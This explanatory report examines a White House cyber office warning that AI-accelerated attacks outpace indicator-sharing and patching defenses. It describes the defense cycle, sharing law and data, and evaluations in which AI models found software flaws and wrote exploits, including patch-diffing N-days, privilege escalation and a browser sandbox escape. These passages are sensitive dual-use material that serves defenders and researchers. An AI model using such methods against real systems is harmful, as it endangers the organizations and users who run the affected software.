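# The White House cyber office's November 2026 warning that AI is outpacing traditional cyber defense

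## Who gave the warning, and what exactly was said?

In early November 2026, the intelligence lead at the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) warned that artificial intelligence is likely to make cyber attacks faster and more numerous, so the traditional rhythm of cyber defense no longer works. Defenders traditionally watch for attacks, collect traces of them, and share the traces so that others can recognize the same attack. This takes time, and much of it depends on people. If attackers use AI to move faster than this process, protection will come only after the damage is done. The public part of the official's remarks contains no evidence on whether attackers are already that fast or soon will be.

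Many intrusions begin with a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a piece of software, or in the way someone has configured it, that an attacker can use. Suppose a company's mail server obeys a specially worded request without checking who sent it. That is a vulnerability, and it can sit there for years before anyone notices. An exploit is the code or procedure that turns the flaw into unauthorized access or control: here, a small program that sends the request and takes over the server. Once the maker of the software learns of the flaw, it can release a patch, an update that removes it. But a patch protects only the machines on which somebody has installed it, so a server can stay open to attack long after the fix exists. (Attackers can also do without a vulnerability altogether, for instance by stealing a password.)

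In cybersecurity, a threat actor is whoever plans or carries out an attack, whether a state intelligence service, a criminal gang or one person. In the ONCD warning, the threat actors are people and governments that use AI as a tool.

### What ONCD does

Congress created ONCD in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. Its Senate-confirmed director advises the president on cybersecurity policy and strategy and coordinates how federal departments carry out that strategy. The office also reviews the departments' cyber budgets and tells them whether their plans fit the strategy. ONCD cannot direct intelligence operations, military operations or criminal investigations, and it does not run anyone's network defense. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of infrastructure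 such as power and water systems. The military defends its own networks, and private companies mostly do the same.

The warning differs in kind from a CISA alert, which usually covers a particular flaw or attack campaign and what to look for or patch. CISA can also order civilian agencies to install a patch by a deadline. The public part of the ONCD remarks mentions no attacker, product or incident. It is an argument about strategy from an office responsible for strategy, not a report that a specific defense had just failed.

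That isn't a good reason to dismiss the warning, because someone in an intelligence post at the White House may well see classified reporting on what foreign states are doing with AI. But if there is classified evidence behind these remarks, it doesn't help outsiders judge them.

### The words on record

The fullest public account is Defense Daily's *ONCD Intelligence Lead Warns of AI Accelerating Cyber Attacks*. Without a subscription, readers can see only the headline, one sentence of paraphrase and the beginning of a quotation.

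According to the reporter's paraphrase, the traditional cadence of defense is "no longer viable" because of an expected acceleration in the speed and scale of attacks, which is "likely to follow the widespread adoption of AI technologies by threat actors." The government and the country therefore urgently need to improve. "No longer viable" is the harshest phrase in the passage, but it is the reporter's, and the official may have used those words or put the point more mildly.

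The official's statement begins, "Historically, we relied on observing threat activity in the wild," meaning in attacks on real victims rather than in laboratory demonstrations. The official then mentioned "gathering static indicators of compromise," which are traces of a known attack, such as a file's fingerprint or a network address, that other defenders can search for. The free text ends mid-sentence with "folding signature-based detections into defensive". A signature-based detection raises an alarm when data matches a stored pattern from an earlier attack.

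This fragment shows which method the official had in mind. Every step in it depends on somebody having been attacked already. The word "static" hints at the complaint, because a fixed trace is useful only while attackers keep leaving the same one. Patching does not appear in the public words, so it is unclear whether the official meant that signatures alone arrive too late or that patches do too. The phrase "traditional cadence" could cover either.

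"Historically" also sounds like the first half of a contrast, and a listener would expect the official to say next what defenders should do now. But the public text contains no remedy beyond the general call to "up its cyber game."

### The speaker and the occasion

Defense Daily identifies the speaker as ONCD's "intelligence lead" in the headline and as "a top government official" in the text. "Intelligence lead" may be shorthand for a longer title. The free portion of the article doesn't include the speaker's name or exact title, the venue or the date. Several people have held senior posts at ONCD, so naming one based on these descriptions would be guesswork.

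The warning was probably given at the CyberSat conference in Reston, Virginia, in early November 2026. On November 3, the trade magazine Via Satellite published a report from Reston, Waterman (2026), *NRO Official Details New Cyber Office With $250M Budget*. The second half of its headline reads "White House Warns of AI-Speed Attacks," which fits ONCD because it is part of the White House. The first half concerns the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the agency that builds and operates American spy satellites. Defense Daily's separate report on that half, *NRO Official Details New Cyber Office With $250 Million Budget*, says Lt. Col. Luke Shibilski described the NRO's new office, which has a staff of more than 600, to CyberSat attendees on a Tuesday. November 3 was a Tuesday, and GovEvents' *Cybersat26*, an events directory listing, places the conference at a Reston hotel on November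 2 and 3. It lists the organizer as Access Intelligence, the company behind both publications.

It would make sense, then, if the publisher had split one conference report into two Defense Daily stories, with the ONCD warning as the second. This is more likely than not. But it remains an inference, because the free text of the ONCD story does not mention CyberSat, and the speakers in the GovEvents listing include nobody from ONCD. (That last point is weak evidence, since conferences add speakers after they advertise.)

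Readers could easily confuse this warning with a similar one about hacking with AI, which a senior Defense Department official gave at CyberSat. Waterman reported it in *DoD Must Embrace Autonomous On-Orbit Cyber Defense, DoD CIO Official Says*. That official called for autonomous cyber defenses in orbit to protect military satellites, and said that adversaries "are actively utilizing machine learning to discover zero-day vulnerabilities," meaning flaws that attackers use before the maker has released a fix. The ONCD speaker neither proposed that remedy nor said that adversaries were already doing this.

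### Three claims in one sentence

ONCD warned that attacks will get faster and more numerous, and that the traditional pace of defense will therefore fail. Someone could accept any one of these three claims and doubt the others.

The public wording fits two ways an attack can get faster. Attackers may need less time to turn a newly disclosed vulnerability into a working exploit, or less time to spread from one compromised machine to the rest of the network. Both can be measured at least roughly, the first by comparing the date a flaw became public with the date of the first known attack on it, and the second by reading the timestamps an intruder leaves behind.

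Scale is harder to measure, because it could mean more attacks or more victims per attack. Attack counts also rise when defenders get better at detecting attacks, so a rising count does not by itself show that attackers are doing more.

Faster attacks and more attacks would also hurt defenders in different ways. If defenders need a week to distribute a signature and attackers finish in two days, extra staff will help only if they shorten that week. If a team can analyze fifty new attacks a day and sixty arrive, its backlog grows by ten a day, even if the attacks are no faster than before. Extra staff, or software that does the same work, would help a lot in that case.

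The claim that the cadence fails also assumes that defenders will not speed up by a similar amount, which isn't obvious, since they can use AI too. The cadence could also fail only partly. A signature that arrives too late for the first ten victims may still protect the next thousand. "No longer viable" is therefore a much stronger claim than "less effective than it was," and the public remarks contain no figures to support even the weaker claim.

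The timing is also a little odd. Defense Daily reported the rise in speed and scale as a forecast: it is "likely," and it depends on a "widespread adoption" whose effects were apparently still to come. Yet the conclusion is in the present tense, as if those effects had already arrived. It probably means that large organizations take years to change their defenses, so a method that will fail soon is already a bad one to plan around. The reporter may also just have condensed a long speech into one sentence.

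The forecast and the conclusion need different tests. If attacks had not sped up by November 2026, the forecast could still come true in 2027, but the claim that the old cadence was already unworkable would look wrong.

### Earlier official warnings

Senior intelligence and cybersecurity officials of the Five Eyes, an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a similar warning in a joint statement on June 22, 2026, before the ONCD official's. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026), a Scripps News article, reports their warning that AI models able to launch major attacks that could overwhelm government and business defenses were months away. *Five Eyes Warns* (Planche, 2026), an article in a Substack newsletter, quotes the officials as writing that the timeline "is not years, it is months" and lists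 the National Security Agency and CISA among the bodies whose officials signed the statement.

Planche takes the statement to mean that AI-enabled attacks are "not a future problem." The quoted words don't quite support that, since something months away is still in the future. A forecast of "months" is also hard to prove wrong, because the word could cover many more than the four-plus months that had passed by the time of the ONCD warning.

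The Five Eyes officials predicted when models able to do serious damage would exist, while the ONCD official described what happens once threat actors use AI widely. Wide use can come long after such models exist if the strongest ones are expensive or their makers control who gets access. The ONCD official was also more specific about what would fail. A warning about overwhelmed defenses could refer to any defense, but the official described one method, learning from past attacks to recognize the next.

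In August the commander of the 16th Air Force, which handles cyber operations for the US Air Force, also gave a warning. At the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in September, Sean Cairncross, then ONCD's director, said the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure," in part by keeping the technology out of the wrong hands, CyberScoop reported. The November forecast depends on attackers adopting the technology, so if this policy works, the faster and more numerous attacks would come later. Cairncross said of the alternative, "Once you fall behind, it is much more difficult to make it up."

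## How does the traditional defense cycle work, and when is it too slow?

Here, "the defense cycle" means the method that the ONCD official began to describe, together with the patching done alongside it. The cycle helps only if the attacker still has many targets left when the detections arrive, so a one-week cycle can be fast enough for one attack and useless against another.

### One attack, step by step

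Suppose a gang finds the mail-server flaw from the earlier example and plans to use it on a few hundred companies. At the first company, its exploit installs a small program that copies the server's incoming mail to a machine the gang rents. After some days, an administrator notices the server sending out far too much data at night and calls in the security team.

The analysts find the program and compute its hash, a short string of characters that a formula derives from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash and different files almost never do, so the hash can be used to identify the program. The server's logs also contain the rented machine's IP address (its numeric address on the internet) and the domain name (the readable name) that the program looked up to find that machine. Hashes, IP addresses and domain names make up most of the indicators of compromise that organizations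 exchange.

Next, an analyst writes a signature. The simplest kind is a list of malicious hashes and addresses. A better one describes a pattern, such as an odd phrase inside the program combined with a certain file structure. Many analysts write these patterns in YARA, a rule language that most large security products can read. They also have to test each rule on harmless files, because a rule that is too broad causes many false alarms. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) reports that one publicly shared rule raised 1,337 false alarms on a test set of about 2,000 harmless files.

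The company then shares what it has, perhaps after its lawyers have reviewed it, and other organizations load the signature into their own tools. This last step can involve several smaller ones, each sensible but time-consuming. A joint inspectors general report that the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) published in December 2025 describes the routine at the Treasury Department's security center. Staff logged incoming indicators in a ticketing system, then scanned the department's network for matches. If they found a threat that nobody outside Treasury knew about, they drafted a warning, which the center's leadership had to approve before other agencies could see it.

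On May 27, 2023, attackers began to exploit a zero-day in MOVEit Transfer, a program that companies use to send each other large files. According to *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026), the program's maker published a notice 4 days later, the US national vulnerability database added an entry after 6 days, and CISA issued an advisory after 11. May 27 was the Saturday of a holiday weekend, and a company whose server the attackers emptied before the following Wednesday had no public warning. CISA was quicker after the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, but its advisory still came four days after the attack. However, a major security vendor had described the methods of DarkSide, the group responsible, 16 days before the attack. A group's methods are often known in advance, but nobody can publish the hash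 of a file until someone has found it.

### The Pyramid of Pain

That difference is the subject of the best-known idea in this field. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report on a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese army, with long appendices of indicators. Bianco (2013), in *The Pyramid of Pain*, complained that almost no one was using them effectively. Defenders talked a lot about the group's domain names, and much less about the data on how its 40-odd tools behaved. The pyramid ranks indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders learn to block them, from the least to the most:

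| Indicator | What the attacker must do once defenders block it |
| --- | --- |
| File hash | Change a single bit of the file |
| IP address | Switch to another machine or proxy service |
| Domain name | Register and host a new name, which may take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Network and host artifacts, such as an odd label that a tool sends with its web requests | Work out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure or rebuild it |
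| Tools | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) | Learn a new way of working, or give up |

Hashes are the most accurate indicators and the easiest to evade. A match is almost never a false alarm, but an attacker can change a file's hash by adding a meaningless byte to the end. IP addresses are almost as easy to evade, because some attackers route their traffic through services that constantly change the address. These attackers may not notice when a defender blocks one.

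At the top, defenders look for the behavior itself. One technique, "pass the hash," lets an intruder log in to other machines with a hash, or scrambled copy, of a password, without knowing the password. (This hash is unrelated to file fingerprints.) Many programs can do this, and new ones are easy to write, but a defender who recognizes the logins in Windows logs doesn't need to know which program the intruder used.

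Bianco based the ranking on his experience as an analyst and gave no measurements to support it. Signatures can fall on different levels of the pyramid. Bianco places a YARA rule that recognizes a program even after moderate changes on the "tools" level, while a rule that matches one exact file belongs at the bottom. The ONCD official's "static indicators" clearly belong at the bottom, but the "signature-based detections" could belong anywhere up to the second-highest level.

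Defenders still use hashes, even though behavior is a much better basis for detection, mostly because hashes are easy to use. A machine can extract a hash in an instant and compare it with millions of files, whereas a behavioral rule takes skill to write and may raise an alert whenever an administrator does something unusual but legitimate. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method for building detections that are both accurate and hard to evade. The method comes from a research center at MITRE, a nonprofit that works for the US government. Bianco's table also reflects the difficulty for human attackers in 2013, and software that rewrites tools on demand could make some of the changes easier.

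### Sharing by machine

Sharing indicators in emails and PDF reports is slow because the recipient has to copy them out. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and MITRE therefore developed STIX, a standard format for threat information that software can read. A STIX record for a malicious address contains the address, a title and a time, and can also name the malware and include a detection rule. TAXII is the matching protocol for sending these records between servers. With both, an organization can in principle receive an indicator and block it automatically.

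CISA's free Automated Indicator Sharing service has followed this pattern since 2016. Participants shared 12 million indicators and defensive measures in 2020, about 810,000 in 2022, and 10.3 million in 2024, according to the DHS inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The total fell mostly because one federal participant left, and it recovered mostly because a company joined that supplied 89% of the service's public collection in 2024. The number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. The service costs about $1 million a month to run.

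The participants DHS OIG interviewed called the service useful. But only 10 of the 135 it approached gave feedback, and people who like a service are more likely to answer questions about it.

CISA has moved away from speed and volume as the main goals. Its *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* explains that speed was the priority in the service's early days, and that practitioners now also want context and precision. The agency also stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 because, according to DOJ OIG, they cost more in technology and staff than their successes justified. That may have more to do with the expense of handling classified information than with the indicators themselves.

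### The 2015 Act and its expiry date

Companies worry that if they share information, a customer might sue over leaked personal data or a regulator might treat the report as a confession. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (called "the 2015 Act" here because it has the same initials as the agency) addresses these fears. It covers indicators, defensive measures and descriptions of attackers' methods, provided that the company shares them for a cybersecurity purpose and removes personal information unrelated to the threat.

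In return, the company gets an exemption from antitrust liability, protection from public-records requests, and preservation of its trade secrets and legal privilege, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). Federal agencies can use the material only for limited purposes. The company gets additional liability protection if it shares through the DHS system.

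As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force only through December 11. It first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12. It lapsed again on January 30, 2026, until the president signed a retroactive renewal on February 3 (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding law then extended it past September 30.

Almost everyone involved wants a longer renewal. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act through 2035, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress on November 1 to keep that provision. The obstacle is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that a long-term renewal include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing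 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step toward a government funding bill that might also include the defense bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) quotes him as saying that negotiations were still going on. It is therefore unclear whether Congress will renew the Act for ten years, extend it by a few more weeks, or let it lapse a third time.

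Sharing would still be legal after a lapse, but it would likely be slower. Kristin Grimes, who heads the FBI's Cyber Law Unit, said on the bureau's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast that older rules protect much of the same information, and told companies not to be fearful. But if a company's lawyers need three days to decide which of those rules applies, the defense cycle gets three days longer for everyone waiting for the indicators.

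### How late, and how incomplete?

Legal permission to share threat intelligence quickly doesn't ensure that organizations do. In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) collected about 6 million unique STIX records from ten public sources, covering October 2014 to April 2023. They compared each record's date with the date the same item first appeared on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files and links for scanning.

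The public sources listed 72% of web addresses on the same day as VirusTotal or earlier, but file hashes took much longer to appear. Jin and colleagues found that the hash of the first known sample of Mirai, malware that hijacked cameras and routers, took 43 days to reach one source and 55 to reach another. For WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, the delays were 109 and 96 days. The other eight sources never listed either sample. Later variants took 10 to 50 days on average, which is still too slow to catch most of a short campaign.

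Many indicators are useful only briefly, so a file hash that arrives after ten days won't help against a file the attacker stopped using after one. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which 54% of malware samples were active for only 24 hours, and note that many spam domains last about a day.

Only 0.09% of the indicators in the older version of STIX included a detection rule that a machine could apply directly. The sources together published an average of 2,063 unique records a day, while one testing institute was registering more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because many new programs are trivial variants of old ones, and one good rule can catch thousands of them.

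Despite these delays, parts of the defense community reacted to WannaCry in much less than three months. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues gathered 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and measured how long after a malware family's public disclosure the first rule for it appeared. The first rule for WannaCry appeared the same day, and the first for Sunburst, the backdoor in the 2020 SolarWinds attack, appeared after two days. So the cycle can run very fast when the whole industry is looking at the same emergency, even if one channel is months behind.

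The first public rule took longer to appear for quieter malware, at 1,236 days for Emotet and 4,589 days for QakBot. Criminals often use these two programs to get a foothold before deploying ransomware. The figures are not fully reliable. The researchers chose only 14 families and dated the rules by looking for family names in file names and in the notes that programmers attach to their changes, so they would have missed an early rule under another name. Commercial products, whose rules are private, may also have caught both programs years earlier.

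The same study reports a median delay of 4.2 years before one public repository copied a rule from another. That delay isn't the time defenders take to install a signature. Many of these repositories are abandoned collections, and the figure wouldn't include a security company that updates its customers every hour.

Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, looked at completeness as well as delay. They took six critical vulnerabilities from 2023 and tracked when 16 providers, some free and some commercial, published the addresses and domains connected with each. They counted from the day the vulnerability became public:

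| Vulnerable product | Days until first indicators | Share of eventual indicators in first batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metabase | 2 | 79% |
| PaperCut | 2 | 39% |
| Axis License Plate Verifier | 3 | 68% |
| Barracuda Email Security Gateway | 8 | 38% |
| Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile | 12 | 78% |
| MOVEit Transfer | 30 | 44% |

The remaining indicators appeared over several weeks, except for MOVEit, where coverage rose from 44% to 98% within five days. "Eventual" covers only indicators known to these providers by the end of the study, so the true shares were probably lower. The 30 days for MOVEit, however, look too pessimistic. CISA had published an advisory listing indicators weeks earlier, so the providers probably knew the addresses but were slow to connect them with this flaw. Six cases are also too few for a meaningful average, and most of the researchers worked for a company that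 sells protection built on such feeds.

Jin and colleagues found that only about 4% of records appeared in more than one source, so a defender who relies on a single feed misses most of what is available. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that gathers indicators from social media posts. In a 31-day comparison with six public feeds, each feed lacked between 83% and 99.6% of the system's indicators. When an indicator appeared in both places (1,126 cases), the system had it first only 18.7% of the time. The feeds' main problem was therefore missing indicators rather than delay, although some of those indicators may have been errors or outside what a given feed was meant to cover.

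### The patch cycle

While analysts look for indicators, a separate process tries to fix the underlying vulnerability. Someone, often an independent researcher, reports it to the software's maker, usually in private so that the maker can prepare a patch before attackers hear of it. When the flaw becomes public, it gets a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which MITRE manages with funding from CISA. People use the number to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. The National Vulnerability Database then adds details such as a severity score out of 10.

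In 2003 Microsoft began releasing most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of each month, and other large software makers followed with fixed dates of their own. A schedule helps administrators, who have to test each patch, find a time to restart the machines, and tell other departments about the downtime. But it also means a finished fix can wait for weeks before it is released. Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and AI has made this faster.

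No organization can install every patch at once, so CISA began in November 2021 to publish a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and a clear remedy exists. The directive that created the catalog, BOD 22-01, required civilian federal agencies to fix listed flaws within two weeks by default, or within six months for flaws with CVE numbers from before 2021. CISA could set a different deadline for any flaw. An earlier directive from 2019 gave agencies 15 days to fix critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones, whether or not anyone was exploiting them. These were the rules before 2026, when CISA issued a new patching directive, BOD 26-04.

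Private companies had no such obligation, though many used the catalog to decide what to patch first.

The catalog has the same weakness as signatures, since a flaw is normally added only after someone has been attacked through it. CISA added the MOVEit flaw on June 2, 2023, and told agencies to fix it by June 23. That deadline was 27 days after the first attack, so an agency could have met it and still have lost its data three weeks earlier.

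Still, a patch removes the flaw itself, so an attacker can't get around it by changing a file or renting a new server, as they can with a signature. But a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, and for that defenders need the indicators again.

### Cycle length against campaign length

How slow is too slow? A simple model helps here. It is this reference's own illustration, and none of its inputs is a measurement. Suppose an attacker spreads a campaign evenly over D days, and the defense cycle takes L days from the first attack until the detection is ready for others to install. The share of targets that defenders can warn in time is then

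1 − L/D, or zero if L is greater than D.

If the defense cycle takes 7 days, defenders can warn 93% of the targets of a 100-day campaign, but only 30% of the targets of a 10-day campaign. If the campaign takes less than a week, they can't warn anyone.

A warning isn't yet protection. Let c be the share of targets that actually install the detection, and m the share of attacks that the detection still matches, given that the attacker may have changed files or addresses in the meantime. The protected share becomes

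c × m × (1 − L/D).

With c = 0.8 and m = 0.5, the 30% falls to 12%, and the 93% for the 100-day campaign falls to 37%. So even the slow campaign gets past the defenses of most of its targets.

Attackers shrink D by working faster and shrink m by varying their files and servers more. A detection near the top of the Pyramid of Pain keeps m high for longer. If attackers hit more targets in the same number of days, the protected share stays the same, but the number of victims rises in proportion.

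More simultaneous campaigns can lengthen L itself. The team in the earlier example can analyze fifty new attacks a day, but sixty arrive. After a month its backlog is 300 attacks, or six days of work, so its 7-day cycle now takes 13 days. The share it can warn in a 10-day campaign drops from 30% to zero, even though no attacker has sped up.

The model also suggests that the most useful improvement depends on how long a campaign lasts. Against the 100-day campaign, halving the cycle to 3.5 days raises protection only from 37% to 39%, while doubling m, so that the detection matches every attack, raises it to 74%. Against the 10-day campaign, the two improvements help about equally, with protection of 26% for the faster cycle and 24% for the better detection. If a campaign is shorter than the cycle, better matching doesn't help unless defenders also shorten the cycle. The ONCD warning is most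 convincing if AI makes many campaigns that short.

Real campaigns rarely spread their attacks so evenly. The formula is too optimistic if attackers hit most of their targets in the first few days, as they may well do when they expect a patch. It is too pessimistic if a small group uses an exploit sparingly for months and others copy it after it becomes public, because most of the victims then come late. L also includes the time before the first victim notices anything, which the attacker can lengthen by being quiet. If an attacker builds a new tool for a single target, sharing that tool's hash protects no one else, however quickly it happens.

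The formula also leaves out the value of late detection. A signature that arrives on day 12 of a 10-day campaign prevents none of the break-ins, but it can still alert a company to an intruder on its network, perhaps before the intruder has stolen or encrypted anything. Whether that helps depends on how quickly the intruder moves after getting in, which the model also omits because it treats an attack as a single moment that a detection either stops or doesn't. In practice, someone usually has to respond to the alarm before the intruder does damage, so an organization that installed the right signature well in advance can still be harmed if nobody looks at the alarm until morning.

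## How does AI shorten the time from software flaw to attack?

The defense cycle begins with a first attack, and an attack through a software flaw needs a working exploit. Writing one used to take an expert days or weeks, even when the flaw was already public. In tests during 2026, AI models did this work in hours, for a few thousand dollars or less. It is much harder to show that AI has sped up real attacks, because the time from flaw to attack had been falling for years before models could write exploits on their own.

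### Two routes to an exploit

Attackers can look for flaws that nobody else knows about by fuzzing, an old method in which a program feeds millions of random inputs to the software and checks for crashes. Fuzzing takes little human effort, but it misses flaws that appear only under an unusual combination of conditions. To find those, someone has to read the code and work out where the programmer's assumptions could fail. Few people do this well, so a lot of code has never been carefully reviewed.

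A language model with tools can search source code for flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic tests this. The model gets a program's source code, an isolated machine to run it on, and a short request to find a vulnerability. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check. Many copies work in parallel on different files, and a final copy discards wrong or trivial reports.

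The other route is to compare a program's patched and unpatched versions to find the flaw the patch fixed. Security people call such a flaw an N-day while some machines still lack the patch. With open-source software, anyone can read the change. With Windows, the attacker has only the compiled program, and reconstructing its logic (reverse engineering) is slow, specialized work.

Attackers often needed weeks or months to develop an exploit after a patch came out, which protected people who patched late. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, point out that WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that a public exploit for the 2023 Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 already-patched flaws took a month or more to exploit. A model can now compare the patched and unpatched versions of a program,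 form a theory about the flaw, and test it on an unpatched machine.

### A crash is not yet an exploit

Reports about AI and hacking often mix up three achievements. The easiest is crashing a program, which shows that an attacker can reach the flaw. A working exploit is harder because it has to make the program do what the attacker wants. An exploit that defeats a hardened system is harder still. Modern systems shuffle the layout of their memory so that attackers can't predict where anything is, and they confine risky programs to a sandbox, a walled-off area with few privileges. Getting past these protections often requires combining several flaws.

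Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organizations, produced results at all three levels. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but do nothing more. According to Carlini and colleagues, the search took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

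The model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, and wrote an exploit that gives anyone on the internet full control of an affected file server. No human helped after the initial request. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had exploited the same flaw only with human guidance. But the flaw was unusually easy to exploit because the protections that normally stop this type of attack did not apply to that piece of code.

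Mythos Preview had more difficulty with Linux. It found a number of flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a remote exploit. It did much better at local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine takes full control of it. In nearly a dozen cases, it did this by combining two to four flaws. In a separate test, the researchers gave it 100 published Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of those. The model may have memorized information about flaws that old, but Carlini and colleagues doubt this because it wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new ones.

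The most quoted result comes from a test in which Anthropic gave its models crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code on web pages, and asked for exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. *Firefox 147*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's safety report, lists 250 attempts per model, for success rates of 0.8% and 72.4%. The test left out the browser's process sandbox and some other protections, so the exploits worked against the engine, not against Firefox as people use it.

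Anthropic's researchers also exploited complete browsers, but with more human help. The model found and combined the necessary flaws by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious. One resulting web page let an attacker write to the core of a visitor's operating system.

Models could write exploits before Mythos Preview. In an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, AI systems produced more than 40 working exploits at about $30 per standard attempt, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits*. The hardest one got past several protections in just over three hours for roughly $50. So Opus 4.6's near-zero score on Firefox understates what models could already do on easier targets.

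### From patch to exploit in an afternoon

The N-day tests matter more for the defense cycle, because most organizations get attacked through flaws that already have a patch. Xiao and colleagues used 18 Firefox patches and 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with its safeguards switched off:

| | Firefox's JavaScript engine | Windows kernel |
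| --- | --- | --- |
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws crashed by Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Flaws crashed by Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Mythos Preview's first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |

The two models were fairly close at causing crashes but far apart at producing exploits, which is why it is useful to distinguish crashes from exploits. Mythos Preview's first Firefox exploit took just under an hour. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model's slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

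The Windows exploits got past the kernel's protections, but an attacker would first need some access to the machine. The Firefox exploits again worked only against the engine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real campaign also needs targets and ways to deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which they tested.

Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered crashes using 13 of them, but this does not contradict the ratings, which are about exploitation rather than crashes. The model also built a full exploit for a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely", which is a clearer counterexample.

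Mozilla, which makes Firefox, adds fixes to its public source code before shipping them to users. For the patches in the test, the median gap was 19 days, and Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit ready 18 days before users could install the fix. If an attacker used such an exploit before the release, the flaw might well be counted as a zero-day, even though the attacker had learned about it from the fix.

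Outside researchers have since built harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two of them. ExploitBench contains 41 old flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome, and scores how far a model gets toward using each flaw to run its own code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 of them. No other model succeeded on any in the same set-up, though one succeeded on two with special software around it. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the records.

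ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws and a two-hour limit per attempt. With the main protections turned off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%), and Opus 4.6 did so in 15 cases. An attacker facing the full protections would probably succeed less often, but would also have more than two hours.

### The models of autumn 2026

By September the older test, ExploitBench, was too easy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, though the model may have seen solutions during training because the test's flaws are public. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. On these, Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The drop from 100% is a good reason to distrust scores on old flaws, although the two tests may also differ in difficulty and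 scoring. Astra also used two previously unknown V8 flaws during the newer test.

OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. The model reached the third level by building an exploit from previously unknown flaws. The exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as somebody opened a file in the browser. OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of attempts or the cost, so it's unclear how reliably the model can do this.

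GPT-6 Astra's results were less favorable in an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, which gives models tasks on real software and hardware without planting any flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra, and on hard tasks from 17% to 39%. Most of the medium and hard tasks remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

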